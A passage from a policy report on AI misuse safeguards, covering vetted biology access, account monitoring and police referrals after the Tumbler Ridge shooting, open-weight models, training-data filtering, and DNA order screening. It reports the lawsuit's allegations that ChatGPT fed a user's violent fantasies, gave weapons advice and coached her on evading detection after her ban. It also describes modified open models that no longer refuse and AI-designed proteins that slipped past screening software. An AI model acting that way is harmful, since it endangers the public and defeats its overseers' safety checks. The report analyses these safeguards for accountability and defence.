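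Checking applicants costs money too. If each application took a specialist five hours, checking 10,000 laboratories would take 50,000 hours, or about 28 people working full-time for a year. A large AI company can afford that. The cost to small laboratories of meeting the company's security requirements could be a bigger obstacle.

Another objection is that respectable institutions can employ dangerous people. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001 came from a scientist at the US Army's own biodefence laboratory. Vetting the institution would not have excluded him. Companies therefore still need to monitor approved users, which worries users with confidential research. Anthropic plans to let business customers keep their data in their own cloud storage and, by default, carry out any human review themselves. This would protect trade secrets,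 but it would also let an organisation with a secret weapons programme review itself.

Applicants who fail vetting can also try another company. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, an independent test, found that the most cautious model refused almost all dangerous biology questions, while the least cautious refused fewer than 10%. A strict programme at one company may therefore inconvenience honest scientists more than determined attackers, unless the permissive models are too weak to help much.

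Vetted access still seems better than opening the strongest biological capabilities to everyone or denying them to every biologist, provided the programmes grow well beyond their first participants. Companies could make the programmes fairer by publishing their criteria, letting rejected applicants appeal and reporting how many applicants they accept from each country. Governments or international health bodies could vouch for public-health laboratories that a company has no good way to assess.

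## Monitoring accounts and reporting users to the police

A classifier scores one conversation at a time, but someone preparing violence may talk to a chatbot for months. AI companies therefore also investigate whole accounts. They can close an account, tell other companies about it or report its owner to the police. In June 2025, OpenAI closed the account of a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. Eight months later she killed eight people, and much of the current debate about when a company should call the police is about OpenAI's decision not to report her.

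### From one flag to an investigation

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company handles accounts and conversations flagged by its automated systems, which include classifiers and reasoning models. A trained employee reviews the flagged exchange, the conversation around it and any relevant earlier behaviour. The employee can dismiss the flag, close the account or pass the case to investigators, who assess the overall risk and may notify the police. Only a small number of cases reach the investigators.

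Earlier conversations matter because each message can look innocent by itself. For example, a user might ask on Monday how late an office building stays open, ask on Wednesday what counts as a threat in employment law, and write on Friday that a former manager will be sorry. Someone who reads only Friday's message sees an angry ex-employee, while someone who reads all three has reason to worry. Context can also clear a user, since a description of a murder is much less alarming when the user has been writing a detective novel.

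Investigators also look for other accounts that belong to the same person or group. These accounts may share payment details or send nearly identical requests. Links between accounts can expose ones that look harmless by themselves, as most of the Russian drone team's accounts did. Information from outside the service can also help. OpenAI began its inquiry into the International Burke Institute with AI-written social media posts, which led it to the institute's website and to the operators' efforts to hide their Russian origins.

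This work takes a lot of staff time. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing content it has to read. Delay is especially harmful because a warning is useless after an attack.

### What a ban can and can't do

Anthropic closed 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). The total covers every kind of violation, including use from countries where Claude isn't available, so it is a poor measure of violent use. The company received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans, about one for every ten appeals. Some wrongly banned people presumably never appealed.

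A banned user can open another account, and the operator of the platform in Anthropic's virology case was back within days. Users can also move to a competitor that doesn't know about the ban, or to a service that keeps no records, where investigators would have no earlier conversations to examine. Once a company closes an account, it can no longer see what the person is planning, so if it tells nobody else, a dangerous person may go unmonitored.

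Companies can partly solve this by sharing indicators, such as web addresses and account names, that others can look for in their own records. OpenAI shares its findings because the people it investigates rarely use only one platform and sometimes use several AI models. Sharing is easy to justify for a network of fake accounts but harder for one person who wrote something alarming, because one company's mistake could lock that person out of every chatbot.

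### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old shot dead her mother and 11-year-old brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a town in northern British Columbia. She then killed five children and an educational assistant at her former school before killing herself. She also wounded 27 people, according to ABC News' *ChatGPT helped school shooter avoid detection as she plotted mass killing* (2026).

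OpenAI vice-president O'Leary (2026) gave the company's version of events in a letter to Canada's AI minister. An automated system detected the teenager's account in June 2025. Employees considered whether she had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. They closed the account but did not refer it to them, because they had not identified "credible and imminent planning".

The teenager then used a second account. OpenAI has a system for catching people who return after a ban, but it discovered this account only after her name became public, and then shared it with the police. A lower threshold for reporting would have changed OpenAI's earlier decision not to report her, but it would not have helped OpenAI notice that she had come back.

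The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) confirmed that OpenAI contacted it after the shooting, according to the Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised in April for not alerting the police. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", DW reports.

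### What the December complaint alleges

On 8 December 2026, lawyers filed an amended complaint in the lawsuits that survivors, victims' relatives and the province brought against OpenAI. The complaint quotes the teenager's chat logs, but no court has ruled on whether its allegations are true.

The complaint alleges that ChatGPT engaged with her fantasies of mass violence for more than a year, gave her advice about weapons and wrote an imaginary news story based on her wish to kill. CBS News' *How ChatGPT helped fuel the Tumbler Ridge shooter's violent fantasies* reports the claim that she played out such an attack dozens of times in these chats. The complaint also alleges that after the ban she told ChatGPT why she had lost her first account, that it advised her on how to avoid detection, and that she was still asking it about school shootings on the day of the attack.

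If this is accurate, ChatGPT's refusals failed badly, whatever OpenAI should have told the police. Quotations from logs are better evidence than a suspect's memory, and OpenAI can check them against the originals. But the plaintiffs' lawyers chose the passages, and the logs can't show what she would have done without a chatbot. US prosecutors say a woman in Washington state also encouraged her, and have charged that woman with conspiracy. They say the woman gave her advice and agreed not to call the police, even after hearing that she had killed her mother and brother.

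Other allegations concern the June 2025 decision. EconoTimes' *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen’s Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) reports the claim that OpenAI rejected two recommendations to refer the account. The province's suit, relying on whistleblowers who spoke to the Wall Street Journal, alleges that Altman and other leaders overruled safety staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026).

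An internal disagreement is quite believable, since OpenAI admits that it considered a referral. The alleged motive is less certain. The complaint argues that OpenAI's leaders kept quiet because the logs would have exposed the company to enormous liability. But in the passages ABC News quotes, the plaintiffs infer this motive from what the company stood to lose, and cite no statement from an executive to support it.

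### OpenAI's threshold for calling the police

OpenAI announced in August 2025 that its reviewers might refer a user to the police if the user posed "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others", as Al-Sibai reported for Futurism. CADE Project's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action* explains that ChatGPT directs suicidal users to helplines, and that OpenAI does not automatically refer them to the police, to protect their privacy.

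A teenager who seriously intends to attack a school next year, but hasn't told the chatbot which school, could fall below a threshold that requires a threat to be "imminent". O'Leary explains in the letter that OpenAI has made its criteria more flexible, so a user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack for the company to report them. Mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would have reported the account it closed in June 2025.

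According to the letter, OpenAI began refining the criteria "several months ago". The letter does not give the date the changes took effect, and Global News could not get it from the company. If they took effect before the shooting, OpenAI could have used them to recheck accounts it had recently closed over violence, including the shooter's. Evan Solomon, the AI minister, later said that OpenAI would review previously flagged cases under the new criteria. OpenAI did not confirm this when BetaKit asked, according to BetaKit's article *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*.

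OpenAI also promised a direct point of contact for the Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) summarises some responses OpenAI announced in October that don't involve the police. ChatGPT will be able to end a conversation in which someone is fixating on violence, and OpenAI may pause the account if this keeps happening. Since July, OpenAI has also alerted parents if it closes their child's account over violence. A parent may be able to help where a police officer would only frighten the child, but the alerts reach only parents who have linked their account to their child's.

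### What happens after a referral

OpenAI made over 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, according to *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026). OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users, so this is probably fewer than one in a million. The company says the referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots, but it hasn't published how many led to arrests, which countries they concerned or how many it made in earlier quarters. It has promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027, but hasn't committed to including this information.

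OpenAI's reports on two users led to different outcomes. One user was a 25-year-old man in Florida who told ChatGPT in March 2026 that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. OpenAI told the FBI, and in May federal agents gave the local sheriff's office two months of his messages. The woman had kept screenshots of threats he had sent her directly, according to IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026). The man pleaded guilty to three charges, including aggravated stalking, and received eight years' probation.

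That referral looks justified, because there was a real target and independent evidence of harassment. It also shows how hard it is to judge a plan from chats. The man had told ChatGPT that he had bought several guns, but his lawyer said he owned none (박, 2026, *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포*). The sheriff's office received the file after the deadline he had set himself had passed.

The other user was a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil, accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI informed the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's justice ministry. The authorities held him for 54 days, then released him with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and complains that OpenAI gave investigators only the farmer's messages, without ChatGPT's replies.

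The Florida file also contained only the user's messages, which is a serious gap because the chatbot's replies might show that a user was taking part in a story, or that the chatbot had urged him on. A company facing lawsuits over what its chatbot wrote also has a reason to leave the replies out, so investigators should ask for the whole conversation before deciding what it means.

The police can also request data from a company. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* reports 146 government requests for the content of conversations in the first half of 2026, along with 28 emergency requests. In the previous half-year, OpenAI received 75 requests for content and ten emergency requests, and disclosed data for only one of the emergency requests. These figures count requests from the authorities, so they shouldn't be added to the 200 referrals.

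Anthropic publishes no count of users it has reported for threats of violence. *Anthropic Reported Users to SFPD for Threats Made in Claude Chats* (2026), an article in the small local outlet The San Francisco Focal, cites records and says the company has filed at least nine police reports in 2026 over threats to its own staff and offices. Five of the reports concerned threats made in conversations with Claude. The company gave the police identifying information about the users, even when its security staff doubted that the threats were credible. Employers often report any threat to their staff, but by this account Anthropic applied a lower threshold than OpenAI applied to the Tumbler Ridge teenager.

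### Missed attacks and false reports

As with classifiers, whatever threshold a company sets for calling the police, it will miss some attackers and report some harmless people. Suppose a company's investigators examine 10,000 worrying accounts a year, and 20 belong to people who will attack someone. Under a strict rule, the company reports 200 accounts to the police, including eight of the 20. Under a looser rule, it reports 2,000, including 15 of the 20. The looser rule gives the police seven more chances to prevent an attack, but the company also reports 1,793 more people who would not have attacked anyone.

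Whether that is worthwhile depends largely on how the police respond. If an officer who knows the family makes a phone call, 256 false reports for each additional attacker might be acceptable. If armed officers break down the door, some of the false reports could themselves lead to injuries. OpenAI made a milder version of this point to the Globe and Mail, according to *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, by Edelson, a law firm campaigning on the case. The company said that too many referrals could distress young people if officers arrived unannounced. That distress is a real harm, but a small one compared with a school shooting.

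A report also doesn't guarantee that the police will prevent violence. In 1969, a student in California told his therapist that he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. The therapist alerted the campus police, who questioned the student and let him go because he seemed rational. He killed her about two months later. In Tumbler Ridge, a report would have given the police eight months to visit the teenager and ask about weapons, but nobody can know whether they would have used that time well.

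### Privacy, fantasy and people who want help

Many users were angry to learn in 2025 that OpenAI employees might read their conversations and call the police. People tell chatbots things they have told nobody else, and few expect a stranger to read them. In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (Geist, 2026), the Canadian law professor Michael Geist accepts that safety and privacy conflict here but argues that companies should be more open rather than report more users to the police. If companies published their reporting criteria and the results, outsiders could judge whether they report the right people. But publication can't fully replace referrals, because it would not warn anyone about a particular attack.

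Another objection is that companies will police fantasy. People write violent fiction, exaggerate when they are angry and imagine things they would never do. In 2015 an American appeals court cleared a New York police officer accused of plotting online to kidnap women, although he had used photographs of women he knew. The judges found too little evidence that he had meant to go beyond fantasy. They could draw on a full trial, while a reviewer at an AI company usually has only the chats and has to decide quickly.

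Fear of being reported to the police might also stop people from asking for help. Unwanted violent thoughts are common, and they horrify many of the people who have them. A chatbot could reassure these people or suggest a therapist, but only if they dare to mention the thoughts.

Therapy offers some evidence for this worry. After Tarasoff's death, California's Supreme Court ruled that therapists must take reasonable steps to protect a patient's intended victim, and many states adopted similar rules. The economist Griffin Edwards compared states and estimated in 2014 that laws requiring therapists to warn potential victims increased homicides by about 5%. Patients may have stopped confiding in therapists, or therapists may have avoided treating dangerous patients. This is only one study, and other differences between the states could explain part of the result. Chatbots are also a poor substitute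 for therapy, so losing those conversations might matter less. If the December complaint is accurate, talking to ChatGPT did not help the Tumbler Ridge teenager.

These objections are good reasons not to report people for violent thoughts alone. They are weaker when a user has named a real person or place, started to prepare, or returned after a ban for the same behaviour. OpenAI's revised criteria seem closer to the right balance than the old ones, because they no longer require a user to describe the whole plan.

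### The lawsuits

By April 2026, OpenAI was responding to a first lawsuit over the Tumbler Ridge shooting. Teachers, students and a principal who were at the school sued on 2 September, alleging that the company had made a "conscious decision" not to warn the authorities, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026). Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI* reports a total of 37 claims.

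British Columbia sued OpenAI on 21 September in federal court in San Francisco. It wants damages to help pay for the recovery, including a new school and mental health care, and an order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence. The province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said OpenAI had refused to share the shooter's chat history with the government (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). OpenAI's policy is to give governments user data only through valid legal process or in an emergency that threatens death or serious injury (OpenAI, 2026). The emergency exception would have been hard to use once the attack was over.

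In September, OpenAI filed dozens of motions to dismiss the victims' lawsuits (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). Its lawyers argued that any case belongs in British Columbia, where the deaths and injuries happened (Proctor, 2026, *OpenAI asks California court to dismiss lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge shooting*). The plaintiffs can reply that OpenAI made the disputed decisions at its headquarters in San Francisco. If the American court agrees with OpenAI, it may never decide whether the company should have warned anyone.

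The suits combine two complaints that would give companies different incentives. If a court held OpenAI responsible for what ChatGPT wrote, companies would have a strong reason to make their chatbots refuse more reliably. If it held OpenAI responsible only for failing to pass on a warning, companies would have a reason to report more people, but also a reason to review fewer conversations, because a company that never reviews violent conversations can't consciously decide to ignore one. A sensible rule would therefore also penalise companies that don't review them.

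### What governments have done

Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI's safety team to Ottawa two weeks after the shooting. According to The Logic, the ministers threatened to impose changes through two new bills, on privacy and online harms, if the company did not make them quickly. O'Leary's letter of commitments came two days after the meeting.

The European Union's Digital Services Act already requires a hosting service that suspects a crime threatening someone's life or safety to promptly inform the authorities. Hosting services store material for their users, and it is unsettled how far the duty covers a private conversation with a chatbot. Anthropic publishes reports under the Act for only some features of Claude.

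US federal law requires online services to report child sexual abuse material that they find, but it imposes no general duty to report threats of violence. OpenAI made 126,597 reports of child abuse material in the first half of 2026 and about 200 referrals over possible violence in the following quarter. Software can recognise many abuse images by matching them to known files, a method that doesn't work for threats. Possessing those images is also a crime, whereas writing a violent message to a chatbot is often legal. A law that copied the child abuse rules and punished companies only for the threats they missed would probably send the police many reports about people who were just angry or writing fiction.

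## Open-weight models and controls outside the model

OpenAI was able to consider reporting the Tumbler Ridge teenager because her ChatGPT conversations took place on the company's servers. If she had downloaded an open-weight model and run it at home, no company would have seen the conversations or had an account to close.

Releasing a model's weights weakens other safeguards too. Whoever runs the model decides whether to run a safety classifier alongside it. A downloaded model keeps its trained refusals, but anyone who has the weights can modify the model, and some people publish versions that no longer refuse. Tech Against Terrorism included two of these versions in its July 2026 test, and they complied with 89% and 100% of its requests.

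Nor can a developer recall a flawed release. It can publish a corrected version, but people who prefer the flawed one can keep it.

An open-weight model can comply with a harmful request without making the user more able to cause harm. The risk from these models therefore depends largely on the knowledge they contain and how far they lag behind the closed models that companies guard.

### The case for releasing weights

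Open release has benefits. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a study of safeguards for open models, lists transparency, research and less concentrated power. Outside researchers can examine an open model's internals, which companies selling access to closed models rarely allow. A hospital can run an open model without sending patients' records to anyone. Open models also give small companies and poorer countries an alternative to a few large suppliers. A biologist whose harmless questions keep triggering a closed model's classifier can use an open model instead.

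Even Tech Against Terrorism does not want a ban on open-weight models. It proposes acting where people distribute and evaluate models, and wants governments to track how versions without safety training circulate. Websites that host models could remove those versions, which would make them harder to find but would not delete the copies people already have.

Some of these benefits don't require releasing the most capable model immediately. A year-old model is probably good enough for a hospital that summarises records. The case for openness is therefore strongest for models that add little to what anyone can already download, and weakest for a model that is the first to help with something very dangerous.

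### How far open models trail

The best open models trail the best closed ones by an estimated four to ten months. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared models on an index combining many tests and found an average gap of four months since January 2026. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. A separate analysis of 17 tests, *How far behind are open models?*, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private questions. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the private tests are probably the better guide.

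A company's safeguards can keep an ability out of general circulation for roughly as long as open-weight models lag behind closed ones, which may be only briefly. Anthropic added extra biological safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Two months later, the Chinese company Alibaba released the weights of a Qwen3 model that scores slightly higher on Epoch's index, at 145.8 against 143.4. The margins of error overlap, and the index measures general ability, so Qwen3 may have been weaker in biology.

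The gap can be larger on particular weapons tasks. In Anthropic's simulated drone strikes, for example, the open model Kimi K3 did far worse than Claude Opus 5. The largest open models also need expensive hardware, which is an obstacle for someone planning an attack at home. That obstacle is temporary, because models able to run on a consumer graphics card catch up with the best models within a year, according to an August 2025 estimate by Epoch.

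### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of training

Removing a model's refusals does not give it knowledge it never learned. O'Brien and colleagues, from the research group EleutherAI, the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, tested this by training several models from scratch. The models all had the same design and 6.9 billion parameters, but some learned from filtered text.

The filter worked in two stages. A program first searched for words associated with biological threats and passed any document that contained fewer than two of them, which was about 92% of the documents. A small classifier then read the rest and decided which to remove. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training. The researchers also trained a model on data from a stricter filter, which skipped the second stage and removed every document the word list caught.

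The researchers tested the filtered models with questions about harmless biology related to weapons work. On one form of the test, in which the models could not compare the possible answers, they did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall. The researchers then tried to teach the missing knowledge back, using about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant scientific text. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as long as models with earlier safeguards, which usually fail within a few hundred rounds of training. Their protection also survived ordinary customisation, unlike the other safeguards.

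This is the best evidence so far that a safeguard can remain in a model's weights after release, but the models were small and weak by 2025 standards, and multiple-choice questions don't test whether a model can guide someone through laboratory work. The researchers also acknowledge that 300 million tokens is not very much. They think an attacker's main obstacle would be finding good training material. The fairly harmless dataset they used cost its makers over $200,000.

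Filtered models can also use information that someone gives them, and they did well when the researchers supplied a passage containing the answer. Someone who already has the right document could read it without AI, which limits how much the model helps, but a beginner may need help to understand it. A second safeguard, which disrupts how the model processes dangerous topics, reduced the problem, but no combination of defences withstood the researchers' strongest attack.

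Filtering removes knowledge that some legitimate users need, and the study could not measure this loss well. High-school and college biology scores stayed about the same, but the researchers left virology and medical genomics out of that check because those subjects overlap with the material they had removed. A virologist would probably find the filtered model much less useful. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company with a closed model could reduce the loss by giving vetted users access to a database of the missing material.

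Filtering training data seems to keep models from learning precise facts but not from behaving badly. Researchers who removed toxic text from training data found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke into misbehaving. Filtering would therefore do little to prevent propaganda, fake news sites or political persuasion, which require no rare knowledge.

Later work suggests that filters could be more precise. In January 2026, Neil Rathi and Alec Radford removed individual tokens from training data instead of whole documents, using medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. This did less damage to neighbouring knowledge and worked better in larger models. In their largest model, it slowed the learning of medicine about as much as a 7,000-fold cut in computing would have. The result is encouraging, but their models were much smaller than the leading open ones. Several large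 developers also filter their data, but when O'Brien and colleagues looked, none had published details of what they removed or how well the filtering worked.

### Laws that require assessment before release

The developer of an open-weight model has to look for dangerous abilities before release. A useful assessment should also cover what the model could do after someone alters it. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in 2025, it trained a version to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, and judged that even this version fell short of its threshold for high risk.

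California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires some disclosure from developers that have used more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model, and places fuller duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a plan for assessing catastrophic risks, follow it and publish a summary of the results when they release a new model. The risks include expert-level help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. A risk counts as catastrophic only if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, so the law is not aimed at most of the attacks that individuals have planned with chatbots.

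The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers can show compliance by following the EU's voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025. Those that sign its safety chapter agree to test for risks including weapons and harmful manipulation, to send the results to the EU's AI Office, and not to release a model whose risks they judge unacceptable. Their safeguards must suit how they release the model, which is a demanding standard for open weights.

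Neither set of rules exempts open models above its threshold. But Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, one of the strongest open models in January 2026, took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ calculations to train, which is about 58% of the European threshold and 6% of the Californian one. Its estimates for several other leading Chinese models of 2025 are even lower. Newer models may have crossed the European threshold, and the European Commission can designate a smaller model that it considers dangerous enough. Still, rules based on training computation can miss a capable model that its developer trained efficiently. The main Chinese developers of open models were also not among the code's original signatories.

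Tech Against Terrorism points out that governments increasingly want to review models before release, but that the reviews focus on hacking and on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and treat terrorism as a secondary concern.

### Screening DNA orders

No chatbot can supply the materials for a weapon. Some biological work requires custom-made DNA, which laboratories order from specialist companies. These companies can check orders without knowing whether the customer used AI, so these checks work equally well against users of open and closed models.

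Screening has two parts. Software compares the sequence a customer orders with those of dangerous pathogens and toxins, and a specialist reviews any worrying match. The company also checks who the customer is and whether they have a legitimate reason for the order. The customer check matters because some of these sequences have both beneficial and harmful uses.

In October 2025, a team led by Microsoft reported in *Science* that AI could weaken the first check. The researchers used AI tools to design tens of thousands of altered versions of dangerous proteins. Screening software missed many of them because they looked less like the originals. The team warned the software's makers and the US government, and spent months on a repair before publishing. The repaired software caught on average about 97% of the versions that seemed most likely to still work. Nobody made the proteins, so it is unknown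 how many would have been dangerous.

The repair shows that defenders can respond, but they will probably have to do so repeatedly. *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, an opinion article in The Scientist, argues that future screening systems should predict what a sequence does instead of only comparing it with known threats. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026) write that new laboratory techniques and AI agents have made current screening insufficient by itself. They work for Sentinel Bio, which funds efforts to improve screening, so they have little reason to exaggerate its weaknesses. They remain optimistic about better screening but are prepared to switch to other controls if it fails.

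Incomplete coverage is as serious a problem as imperfect software. If 80% of suppliers screen, and each has a 90% chance of catching a dangerous order, someone who picks a supplier at random has a 72% chance of getting caught. But someone who knows which suppliers don't screen can avoid detection entirely. Monrad and colleagues therefore want more suppliers to screen, and policies that keep buyers uncertain about which ones do.

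### Screening rules in the US, Britain and the EU

The US government first published voluntary guidance on nucleic acid screening in 2010, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026). The Biden administration later tied screening to research funding, and in May 2025 the Trump administration ordered a replacement. The replacement came out on 5 November 2026, 15 months late, and takes full effect in October 2027.

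NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that the policy requires anyone who receives federal money for life sciences to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers. These suppliers must use screening software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has checked, verify their customers and keep records for at least eight years. Suspicious orders go to federal authorities such as the FBI. Machines that make DNA inside a laboratory must also block jobs that approved software has not cleared. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution.

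This is a clear improvement on relying on suppliers' own assurances. Its main weakness is that it exempts privately funded laboratories and individuals, and terrorists are unlikely to have federal funding. Suppliers that serve both federally funded and exempt customers may choose to screen everyone, but they don't have to. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports other experts' concerns. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University notes that the rules don't apply to machines already in use and that synthetic DNA is only one route to a dangerous pathogen. Drew Endy of Stanford calls the policy real progress but doubts that NIST will have enough money for the work.

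Congress could extend screening to every customer. A Senate bill introduced in January 2026 would direct the Commerce Department to require suppliers to check orders and customers, according to National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). The House has a similar bill, and NTI reports that major American suppliers support a law covering the whole market. Their reasons are commercial as well as safety-related, since companies that screen now compete with rivals that save money by not screening.

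Screening of synthetic DNA is still voluntary in Britain. The government published guidance in October 2024 for everyone who supplies or uses synthetic DNA there. By August 2026 ministers were considering a legal requirement, according to unnamed sources in The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026). *Competitive Compliance* (Franz, Hovde and Weathers, 2026) cites a UK-focused estimate that screening brings £3.50 in security benefits for every £1 spent. Any such estimate depends heavily on the unknown probability of an attack.

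Screening practices in the EU are uneven. RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* compares voluntary guidance, conditions on EU research funding and a binding law. The European Commission proposed a binding law, the Biotech Act, in December 2025, but the European Parliament and member states must agree before it becomes law. American rules may affect practices abroad sooner. Hopkins (2026) argues in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that foreign suppliers may adopt screening to keep their American customers.

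### Explosives and weapons parts

Terrorists use bombs more often than biological weapons, and governments restrict some of the chemicals used to make explosives. EU law bars members of the public from buying certain ones without a licence, and sellers must report suspicious purchases within 24 hours. A chatbot's advice is less useful to someone who can't get the ingredients, and trying to buy them may alert the police. But governments can't restrict everything that a bomb-maker might try, because many household products have legitimate uses.

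Export controls do a similar job for missile parts and other military components. The procurement manager at the Moscow design bureau used Claude to write about evading such controls, which suggests that they caused the bureau at least some difficulty. Export controls work less well against small drones, because these use motors, cameras and circuit boards that hobbyists and ordinary businesses buy in huge numbers.
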